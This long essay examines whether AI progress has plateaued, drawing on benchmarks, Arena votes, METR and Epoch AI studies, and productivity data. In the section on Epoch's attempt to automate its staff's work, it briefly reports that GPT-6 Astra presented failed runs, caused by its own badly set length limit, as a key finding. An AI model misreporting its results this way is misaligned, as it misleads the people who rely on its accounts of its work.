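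Zvi thought GPT-4.5 had excellent taste, but still preferred the older model's answer on three of the five prompts, usually because both answers were bad and the older model's seemed slightly less bad. Zvi then asked Claude which answers were better and got results that looked random. Zvi also saw a risk of circularity, since "taste" can come to mean whatever people with taste prefer. If voters are judged to have taste because they like GPT-4.5, and only their approval is evidence of quality, no vote could count against the model.

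One critic objected that nobody had needed taste to appreciate earlier models. When GPT-4 came out, people quickly found and widely shared puzzles that it solved and GPT-3.5 did not. The pairs that Karpathy posted looked alike and had the same faults. Karpathy remembered GPT-4's arrival differently, recalling a hackathon where people struggled to find prompts that clearly showed it was better. Both memories could be accurate if the examples were rare but convincing once found. The critic's main point still holds, because GPT-4.5's admirers were offering few such examples.

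### How expert voters treated GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 lost 17 points on Arena's expert prompts, compared with a median loss of nine points for models without reasoning. This suggests that its gains were not simply too subtle for ordinary users, because expert voters should then have rated it more highly than general voters did.

However, Arena scores are relative, and GPT-4o did even worse on expert prompts. LMArena found that GPT-4o's versions lost 29 to 39 points, while ChatGPT-4o-latest, the version closest to what ChatGPT users had, lost 18. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o was therefore at least as large with expert voters as with general ones. It may have been 10 to 20 points larger, but the margins of error on expert scores are too wide to be sure that it grew at all.

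The 17 points are evidence against the idea that GPT-4.5 was a great model that only experts could appreciate, but they don't show that experts missed its improvement over GPT-4o. Expert prompts are also mostly a poor test of humour or prose, the qualities at issue in the dispute about taste.

### Many small steps

Another reply to the critic was that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong model, GPT-4o, instead of the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Both earlier models had a 4 in their names, but OpenAI had improved its models several times between them. A large improvement can go unnoticed when it is spread over several models, because each one resembles the one before it.

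The 70 to 30 result for GPT-4 corresponds to a lead of about 147 Arena points. Had OpenAI released the same improvement in three equal steps, nobody would have called any of them a leap. Each model would have led the previous one by 49 points and won 57% of the votes, the same share that GPT-4.5 won on everyday queries.

To compare the sizes of the steps we need a scale that covers models released years apart. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt at one. It combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, along with a slope a for how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score on a test is

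1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch AI picks the values that best fit the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through models that took both tests. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
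| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o, latest version listed | November 2024 | 129.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored 7.4 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, about the same as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. Yet its lead in human preference was only a third as large as GPT-4's on everyday queries, and about two-thirds as large on professional ones. If the two gains in capability were equal, this is good evidence that people had become less able to notice a gain of that size, or had less use for it, particularly on easy requests. But the two comparisons used different queries, and the index is imprecise for older models. GPT-4's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133.

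The scores in the table may also explain why GPT-4.5 seemed so unimpressive to people who followed the field. It scored five points below o1, which was already available, so it did not raise the best score.

New models have also taken the lead more often. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. People who try every new leader see a series of small changes, but they can see the combined effect by going back to an old model. In August 2025 Peter Gostev, who tracks AI models, tried to compare a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with current models and struggled to find an interesting task that the old model could do at all.

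### The verdicts on GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a picture from a Star Wars film. At the launch, he said using the model was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a set of models behind a router, which sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons before answering.

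In *GPT-5*, Marcus called the release "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Marcus argued that it was barely better than xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and worse on one set of visual puzzles. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and made mistakes about the parts of a bicycle. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a radical advance, so in Marcus's view a merely incremental GPT-5 showed that making models larger would not lead to human-level AI. Marcus acknowledged "real progress on some dimensions".

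The introduction to Cal Newport's New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) described GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress had stalled. In the article and a companion post, Newport, a computer scientist, attributed the leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to larger pretraining runs. When those runs began to bring less improvement, companies turned to refining models they had already pretrained. The companion post, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, compares this to tuning up a car instead of building a faster one. Refinement produced better scores on particular tests but not, Newport thought, the broad leaps of earlier years. A New Scientist headline also said that GPT-5's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down".

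Some people who called GPT-5 a disappointment meant only that it fell short of expectations. An AI researcher told Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, that the model would be better, but a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting".

Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The safety advocate Dave Kasten found that people in Washington who barely used AI were already asking what would follow GPT-5's failure. Zvi, in *GPT-5*, worried that these reactions would lead to bad policy, but doubted that they explained the government's willingness to sell AI chips abroad, which predated GPT-5.

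### How large was the leap from GPT-4?

In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a reply to these articles, Lovely reports asking New Scientist's writer, Alex Wilkins, which tests showed the slowdown. Wilkins named two, including HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs that must pass automatic checks. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%, so the 26-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks much smaller than the 67-point gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

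No model could have repeated GPT-4's 67-point gain, because only 33 points remained. Measured by failures, GPT-5 made the larger improvement. GPT-4 cut the failure rate from 100% to 33%, or threefold, and GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, or fivefold. On the curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, the 26.4-point rise from 67% to 93.4% takes as much added capability as the 44-point rise from 23% to 67%.

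None of this proves that GPT-5's leap was larger. A score of zero doesn't show how far below the test's level GPT-3 was, and someone who wants a working program may care more about a model going from never succeeding to usually succeeding than from usually to nearly always. HumanEval was also too easy by then to measure much, since OpenAI's o4-mini, an older and smaller model, had already scored 99%.

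Wilkins's other example was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%. Comparing failure rates instead of scores favors GPT-5 less here. GPT-4 cut the failure rate to a quarter of GPT-3's, from 56% to 14%. The best models in 2025 scored around 93%, which only halved it again.

Epoch AI tried to avoid the problem by using different tests for each generation, all prominent at the time and all ones on which the older model had scored poorly. By that comparison, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 improved dramatically on their predecessors. Epoch AI called the method naive. It also favours large gains, because low scores for the older model leave the newer one plenty of room to improve. The comparison shows that GPT-5 could do many things that GPT-4 could not, but it is a poor way to decide which model improved more on its predecessor.

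METR's time horizons are better suited to that. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the programming tasks that the model can complete half the time. Lovely lists time horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI puts the gains at 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Lovely read this as a relative slowdown, but the second gain also took less time. The 36-fold increase was 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.6 months. The 25-fold increase was 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. The pace was therefore about the same, at least for programming tasks.

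### What people compared GPT-5 with

Marcus could still be right that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 was 24 points ahead of GPT-4, but only 3.2 ahead of o3, 2.6 ahead of Grok 4 and 1.3 ahead of o3-pro, a costlier version of o3. Someone who had used the best models all summer should have found it only a slight improvement, and many did. Wildeford reports in *GPT-5* that the mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real improvement in mathematical work.

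These skilled testers seem to have judged the step from o3 to GPT-5 correctly, but commentators then mistook that small step for a measure of progress since GPT-4. As Lovely pointed out, people had compared GPT-4 with a model almost three years older, but they were comparing GPT-5 with rivals that were a few months old.

The name encouraged this. Lovely, Wildeford and the newsletter Understanding AI suggested that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to an earlier reasoning model. If OpenAI had given it to o1, that release would have been 12.5 points ahead of GPT-4o, and the same progress over the same two years might have looked like a triumph.

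GPT-5 used less computing in training than GPT-4.5 had, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, so it was also not the test of scale that Marcus took it for. It used less because the new methods for training reasoning models could match an older model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Altman said OpenAI had chosen to make a model that was cheap to run rather than another giant one. GPT-4.5 is better evidence on scale, and it gives some support to Newport's history. Its much larger pretraining brought a gain of 7.4 points over GPT-4o, while the reasoning methods behind o1 brought 12.5.

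### The router and the models people had never tried

Many early users were not using the model that had produced the test scores. Altman said the router had been out of order for much of launch day, which may have made GPT-5 seem less capable (9to5Mac, 2025). OpenAI's results came from high reasoning effort, which a note in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes as the upper limit of what a user might experience.

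The router remained unpredictable after OpenAI repaired it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, found that a user sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi collected dozens of reactions but often couldn't tell which model a person was reacting to. One user rated the fast version at or slightly below GPT-4o and the reasoning version above o3.

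Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to choose it from a menu. According to figures from Altman that Willison recorded on 10 August, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, used one on a given day. Within days of the launch, those shares had risen to 7% and 24%. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of users paid nothing, which implies that roughly one user in a hundred used a reasoning model on a typical day before GPT-5, and one in fourteen afterwards. The share who tried one over a month would have been higher.

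Most ChatGPT users saw none of the 17-point rise in the index from GPT-4o to o3 because they never opened o3. The argument about ceilings and judges leaves out this cause. Users might easily have recognised the improvement if they had tried it. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) used Altman's figures to explain why OpenAI and the public saw GPT-5 so differently.

Lack of exposure to reasoning models is not the whole explanation, because more exposure does not guarantee a better impression. GPT-5 gave many free users their first answers from a reasoning model, and Qureshi thought it was a huge upgrade for the typical user. But Zvi found the default version not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o in normal use, and the volunteers on SEAL Showdown ranked GPT-5's reasoning versions well below its chat version.

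More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, but that is fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Businesses seem to have reacted differently. Altman said their demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the release, although some may only have been trying GPT-5 out.

Task ceilings probably explain part of the typical user's indifference, as Zvi argued. Altman told reporters that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better", while AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Zvi took this to mean that casual conversation had little room left for improvement but programming and longer tasks had plenty.

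Wildeford went further and compared Arena's voters to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. That is too harsh on the voters, who ranked GPT-5 first when it launched. Its lead over Google's Gemini on Arena was slight, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the index was also only about four points.

### How the verdicts fared

For three months, people who saw a plateau could have pointed to Epoch AI's index as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored 150.3, almost the same as GPT-5. Five days later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 set a record of 161 in June 2026, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

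The best score rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, as much as it had risen in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI had already found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, and that the acceleration began around April 2024. The November 2024 and August 2025 stories about a slowdown therefore both appeared after measured progress had sped up.

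Newport had asked whether AI was about as good as it would be "for a while", but measured capability kept improving, and the slowdown New Scientist had written about did not happen. Newport was right that companies had shifted their effort away from pretraining, but the methods that replaced it produced more than the incremental gains he expected.

Marcus's record is more mixed. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 was unlikely to stay in the lead for more than a couple of months, and OpenAI lost the lead on the index after a little over three. Leading models also still fail on some easy questions. But the idea that the field had hit a wall turned out to be wrong in 2026, when AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Marcus's objection to pure scaling is harder to judge, because companies increased pretraining and improved their other methods at the same time.

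Marcus also told Newport that few companies seemed to find 2025's models much more useful than 2024's, despite the better test results. Epoch AI builds the index entirely from tests, so it doesn't measure how useful companies find the models.

The optimists also made a doubtful inference. Wildeford correctly observed that GPT-5 followed the existing trend exactly, but took this as strong evidence against very fast progress from the new training methods. One release on the trend line is weak evidence about the next five, and the index then rose faster than before.

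### The reception of the 2026 releases

Reactions in 2026 did not follow the index closely. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* praised OpenAI's model but found no step change in its core abilities. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Karpathy called it a step change as large as the one the previous November and singled out long sessions on very difficult problems, according to *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying it was the biggest step up since Opus 4.5, though Cherny works for Anthropic and had an obvious interest in saying so.

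Yet Fable 5 had beaten the previous record by a single point, a smaller margin than GPT-5's over o3. Part of the explanation may be that people compare a new model with the one they have been using. Fable 5 was Anthropic's first model to lead the index in over a year, so the improvement would have been larger for someone moving from an older Claude model than for someone moving from GPT-5.5 Pro. Karpathy's example also involved long, difficult work, where small gains in reliability add up and an expert can see the result.

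Opus 5 got a less favorable response. It scored 159 and matched Fable 5 on software engineering, but Smol AI recorded mixed reactions. Some users disputed the scores, and others called the model "incredibly underrated".

All of these reactions come from people who work with AI or write about it, and most of them were thinking of programming. But not all technical users noticed the progress of 2026, as way0utwest's experience with the Sonnet models shows.

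## The case that users are right

People who see no improvement in AI may be right about the tasks they use it for. Many use it for similar tasks every month. If a new model does those tasks no better than the old one, it has not improved for them, even if it is better at mathematics. This explanation accepts what users report, whereas the claim that they can't see the gains may be impossible to refute.

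Users can be right that AI has plateaued even if new models can do more than old ones, because the new models may do no more for a particular person. A novelist can experience this plateau in usefulness while a programmer's tools improve every month. So someone who says AI has stalled and someone who points to rising test scores can both be right, if the first means usefulness and the second means capability.

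Task ceilings partly support the users' view. If an old model already gave the best possible answer to a request, the user is right that a new model is no more useful for that request. Users can be wrong when the limit is their ability to judge answers, because they can benefit from an improvement without noticing it. A patient who gets safer advice about two medicines from a new model is better off even if the old model's answer looked equally good.

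### When better work saves no time

Even a large improvement can leave a model no more useful. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand. With AI, a person spends r hours checking the result and then repairs the fraction q that falls short. Repairing a part takes k times as long as doing it from scratch. The time saved is

T − r − kqT

If a four-hour task takes an hour to check, and repairing the model's mistakes takes twice as long as doing that work from scratch, a model saves time only if it gets more than 62.5% of the work right. At 65% it saves 12 minutes, and at 82% it saves about an hour and a half. A model that went from 20% to 60% would be much better than before, but using it would still take longer than doing the task without it.

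Price matters too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2" and that AI's impact is very unevenly spread across the economy. So their test, GDPx, covers the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but an estate agent has no reason to expect a model with a higher GDPx score to be more useful at work.

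### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the Capabilities Index, has tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). The score is the share of the requirements for human work that a model's output met. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, held in November.

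| Model | Round | Capabilities Index | Score by hand grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

In November the two leading models roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when people graded the work. The graders could see a difference that the index did not show. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, however, so Fable isn't the better model for everyone.

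OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index between the rounds but did not improve in the hand grading. If the rounds are comparable, an Epoch researcher who switched from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would have been right to say the newer model was no better for this work. A colleague who switched from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 should have noticed a large improvement.

The comparison is rough because Epoch may have changed the tasks or the grading, and there were few tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Chance would then rarely produce a gap of 17 points, but it could easily hide a gain of five.

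In November, none of the six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's style. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

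These failures support users who say that high scores exaggerate what AI can do for them. But Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as they do more of the work.

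An employee's standard is also high. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A draft that falls short of an employee's standard can still save time if it is quick to check and fix.

### Work that needs judgment

METR's latest results also suggest that progress depends on the kind of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. They added tasks that were more open-ended than METR's earlier ones, and tasks that would take people far longer.

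*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

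One likely reason is that training by trial and error works best when a program can check each answer immediately, as it often can in mathematics and coding. This training is much harder when nobody will know for months whether a choice was good, such as which research direction to pursue. People who mostly make such choices in their work could therefore be right to report a plateau while coding scores rise.

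However, this result can't show whether models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR's staff would have found none of the designs useful even if older models' designs were hopeless and newer models' designs were nearly good enough. For someone who needs a finished evaluation, both are equally unhelpful.

OpenAI's data on its own research show large gains alongside low reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks without human help. These figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

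| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A researcher who delegated ten of the shorter tasks to an agent would have got back about two finished ones in March and four or five in October, a difference that is easy to notice. But a researcher who delegates only work that an agent finishes at least four times out of five would not have delegated these tasks in either month.

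The success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test that code by running it, so a lack of checkable results can't fully explain why models do badly at some kinds of work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that figures like these undermine the best-known measures of progress. Naam used the Capabilities Index to extend METR's time horizons to newer models, and estimated that on 1 September the best model should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's central estimate from real work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the extrapolated figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

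Naam considers the reply that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of requests fail because nobody could fulfill them. A model would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it could do only on much shorter tasks. The 12-minute figure could therefore greatly understate what models can do with a well-specified job.

Even so, if people often give AI vague or impossible tasks, the low figure may describe its usefulness to them quite well. Naam makes a good case that test results overstate how much work people can hand over to AI. But that is different from a plateau, since the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

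### Complaints that newer models write worse

Writing is another area where users could be right, because no program can reliably check whether prose is good. In 2026 users complained that newer models wrote worse than older ones. Sam Altman conceded in January that OpenAI had got the writing in GPT-5.2 wrong, after putting most of its effort into reasoning and coding. This is good evidence about GPT-5.2, because Altman had little reason to admit a fault that did not exist, but it is weak evidence about other companies' models.

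In a proper test, trained readers would compare successive models' prose without knowing which model wrote it. The closest results are for older models, and they are mixed. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on creative requests, while Surge AI's evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The claim that AI writing declined across the industry in 2026 therefore rests mainly on anecdotes.

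People may also have grown tired of a style that has not changed. A phrase that seems clever at first can become irritating with repetition. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters increasingly rejected both answers from the same pairs of models, which would fit this explanation, although their data contain no text and end in 2024. A model becomes less useful to someone who is tired of its style, even if it is as capable as before.

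A chatbot's usual prose can also be a poor guide to what the model could write. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, further training on one author's books reversed trained readers' preference for human writing. So bland prose may reflect how a company chose to train its chatbot more than a limit on the model's ability. But users can judge only the version they get, and they are right to be disappointed if it writes poorly.

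### Productivity gains that are hard to find

If AI were making people much more productive across the economy, output per hour should eventually rise. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that increase comes from spending on AI and would have occurred even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

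This evidence helps the users' case because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest one reason the economic impact has been slow: work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix every mistake. Once a model meets the full standard, people can hand over the whole task. Productivity could therefore stay almost flat for years and then rise quickly, even if models improved steadily.

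National productivity figures are too coarse to show whether one year's models are more useful than the previous year's. If people used AI for 1% of their working hours and worked twice as fast in those hours, output per hour would rise by only about 1%. Productivity growth can easily change by that much from year to year for other reasons. The figures also leave out most of the benefit of personal use, such as a better holiday plan.

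Many jobs also contain a lot of work that a better model can't speed up. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. Mollick thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, although leading models still fail some easy questions. But Mollick also points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

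Suppose AI can help with 30% of a job. If it doubles the speed of that part, the whole job takes 15% less time. A second doubling saves only another 7.5% of the original time, and even if AI did its part instantly, 70% of the work would remain. Workers could therefore notice each improvement less than the one before, even though the model improved by the same factor each time.

The effect may be much larger where AI is already central to the work. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't properly check that estimate. Even if the estimate is right, gains could still be small almost everywhere else.

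### How far to trust people's own reports

The case for users is weaker if they can't tell how much AI helps them. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

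A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers had been far too optimistic.

People who report that AI has stopped helping may be mistaken, but so may the enthusiasts who call each release a huge improvement. In this trial, people's impressions of AI were much more favorable than the results justified, so we can't assume that impressions understate its progress.

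However, the trial compared AI with no AI, while a plateau concerns a new model compared with an old one. If people overestimated every model's help by the same amount, they could still tell whether the help had increased. But if they tended to say that AI saved them about a fifth of their time, regardless of how much it really saved, their reports would stay the same even if the models improved a lot. The trial did not compare people's impressions of different generations of models, so we can't tell from it which of these happens.

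Later models seem to have done better. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says new data suggest a material speed-up for developers, but also that this kind of trial is now unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to do it unaided. Others ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

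METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed. That conclusion depends partly on the developers having correctly judged which tasks AI would speed up, and developers had overestimated its help the year before. They could still have known where AI helped most, even if they exaggerated how much. Their reluctance to work without it also shows that they valued it, perhaps partly because it made work less tiring as well as faster.

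METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

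That is direct evidence, independent of anyone's impression, that a newer model can be much more useful than an older one. Each participant worked with only one of the models, so nobody could have noticed the difference during the experiment. But it was a pilot with a single task, and models have become good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as a script's running time. The same comparison on a research plan or a wedding speech might show a much smaller gain, or none.

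## How to tell an unseen gain from no gain

One objection to the idea that people miss real gains is that no observation could count against it, which leaves little reason to believe it. If people notice no progress, its supporters can still say that AI is improving in ways people can't see. The blogger Goedecke thinks the argument over stagnation never ends because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model is good.

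But if something specific hides an improvement, taking it away should bring the improvement into view. If there was no improvement, nothing should appear.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose people compare a new model with an older one on everyday requests and show no preference for the new one. Researchers then change one thing at a time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Harder requests, same judges | Expert judges or more time, same requests | Same style for both answers |
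|---|---|---|---|
| Task ceiling | New model pulls ahead | Still no difference | Still no difference |
| Judge's limit | Little or no difference | New model pulls ahead | Little or no difference |
| Style effect | Style still sways the vote | Style may matter less | Preference shifts |
| Real stall | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Even when capability has stalled, a new model could win votes because its style is more pleasant. Its lead would then disappear once both models' answers had the same style.

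The first two explanations can also both be true, as Lovely argued. In that case, changing only the requests or only the judges may reveal very little. For example, experts would find no difference between two equally good recipes, and laypeople would miss a real difference between two legal contracts. Researchers would need experts to judge responses to hard requests before they could conclude that nothing had improved.

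People who believe a model has improved in ways users can't see can still dismiss any test in which experts see no difference, by saying that the requests were too easy or the experts not expert enough. To prevent this, they should state before the test which requests and judges would reveal the gain, and how large it should be.

### How far a verdict should change the odds

Failing to see progress does count against progress, but how much depends on who failed to see it. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AI has stalled. Casual users report no progress 70% of the time when models are improving and 95% of the time when they are not. After hearing such a report, the chance of a stall should be

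0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 25%

For experts working on hard tasks, suppose the two rates are 20% and 90%. Their report of no progress would raise the chance of a stall to 53%. The rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but they also show what the opposite verdicts would imply:

| Verdict | Chance of it if AI is improving | Chance of it if AI has stalled | Chance of a stall after hearing it |
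|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users see no progress | 70% | 95% | 25% |
| Experts on hard tasks see no progress | 20% | 90% | 53% |
| Casual users see progress | 30% | 5% | 4% |
| Experts on hard tasks see progress | 80% | 10% | 3% |

Under these assumptions, casual users give strong evidence when they notice an improvement and weak evidence when they don't. The complaint that claims of unseen gains can't be refuted would be fair against someone who thought experts on hard tasks were just as likely to report no progress whether or not the model had improved.

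Reports of a stall from many casual users are not independent evidence, because people who make similar easy requests run into the same ceiling. If one of them can't see an improvement for this reason, the others probably can't either. Ten independent reports would raise the chance of a stall from 20% to 84%, but with this overlap the true figure should be much closer to 25%, which is what a single report would give.

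### Varying the requests and the judges separately

The cleanest test has four groups: laypeople and experts, each judging both easy and hard requests. The earlier formula for an imperfect judge shows what to expect. If the new model's answers are better by 0.1 units on easy requests and 1 unit on hard ones, and laypeople's errors are five times as large as experts', the new model should win these shares of the votes:

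| Judges | Easy requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 51% | 56% |
| Experts | 53% | 76% |

If progress had really stalled, all four shares would be about 50%. It would take about 40 votes to detect the experts' preference on hard requests, but more than 800 to detect the laypeople's.

LMArena's expert ranking changes the prompts and the voters together, so it compares only two opposite corners of this table.

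Even a study designed to vary raters' expertise can also change the questions they judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had researchers compare AI-written reports, first on existing scientific questions in or near their fields and later on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. An AI judge's scores agreed with the researchers' preferences 65.0% of the time in the first round and 57.3% in the second, perhaps because the AI missed things that only a specialist would notice. But the second round also replaced one of the AI systems and added a judge. The gap could also easily be due to chance, since there were only 60 comparisons in the first round and 75 in the second.

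Expert judging is slow and expensive. In the main part of the study, an expert took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports. Two experts judged each of 200 sets, which adds up to at least 300 hours. At the average rate of $31 an hour, that is more than $9,000. Doctors and lawyers would presumably cost much more.

Experts also disagree. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports 55% of the time. If only one of them declared a tie, that counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit in those cases raises agreement to 82.9%. Half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, so they may have given full credit, which would mean the experts chose opposite winners only about 17% of the time. Agreement was lower when the AI systems were close in quality, as consecutive releases often are.

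If raters disagree because of random errors, a larger panel is more likely to identify the better output. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI research reports, and two experts agreed 58% of the time on average. If one report in each pair was better and the experts erred independently, each expert was right about 70% of the time, and a majority of the five would be right about 84% of the time.

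A panel's average can mislead if experts want different things, because opposing preferences cancel out. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study such disagreement rather than treat it only as noise. Researchers can check whether experts disagree or are just guessing by showing them some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Experts who were guessing will often contradict themselves, while those with different priorities will mostly repeat their choices.

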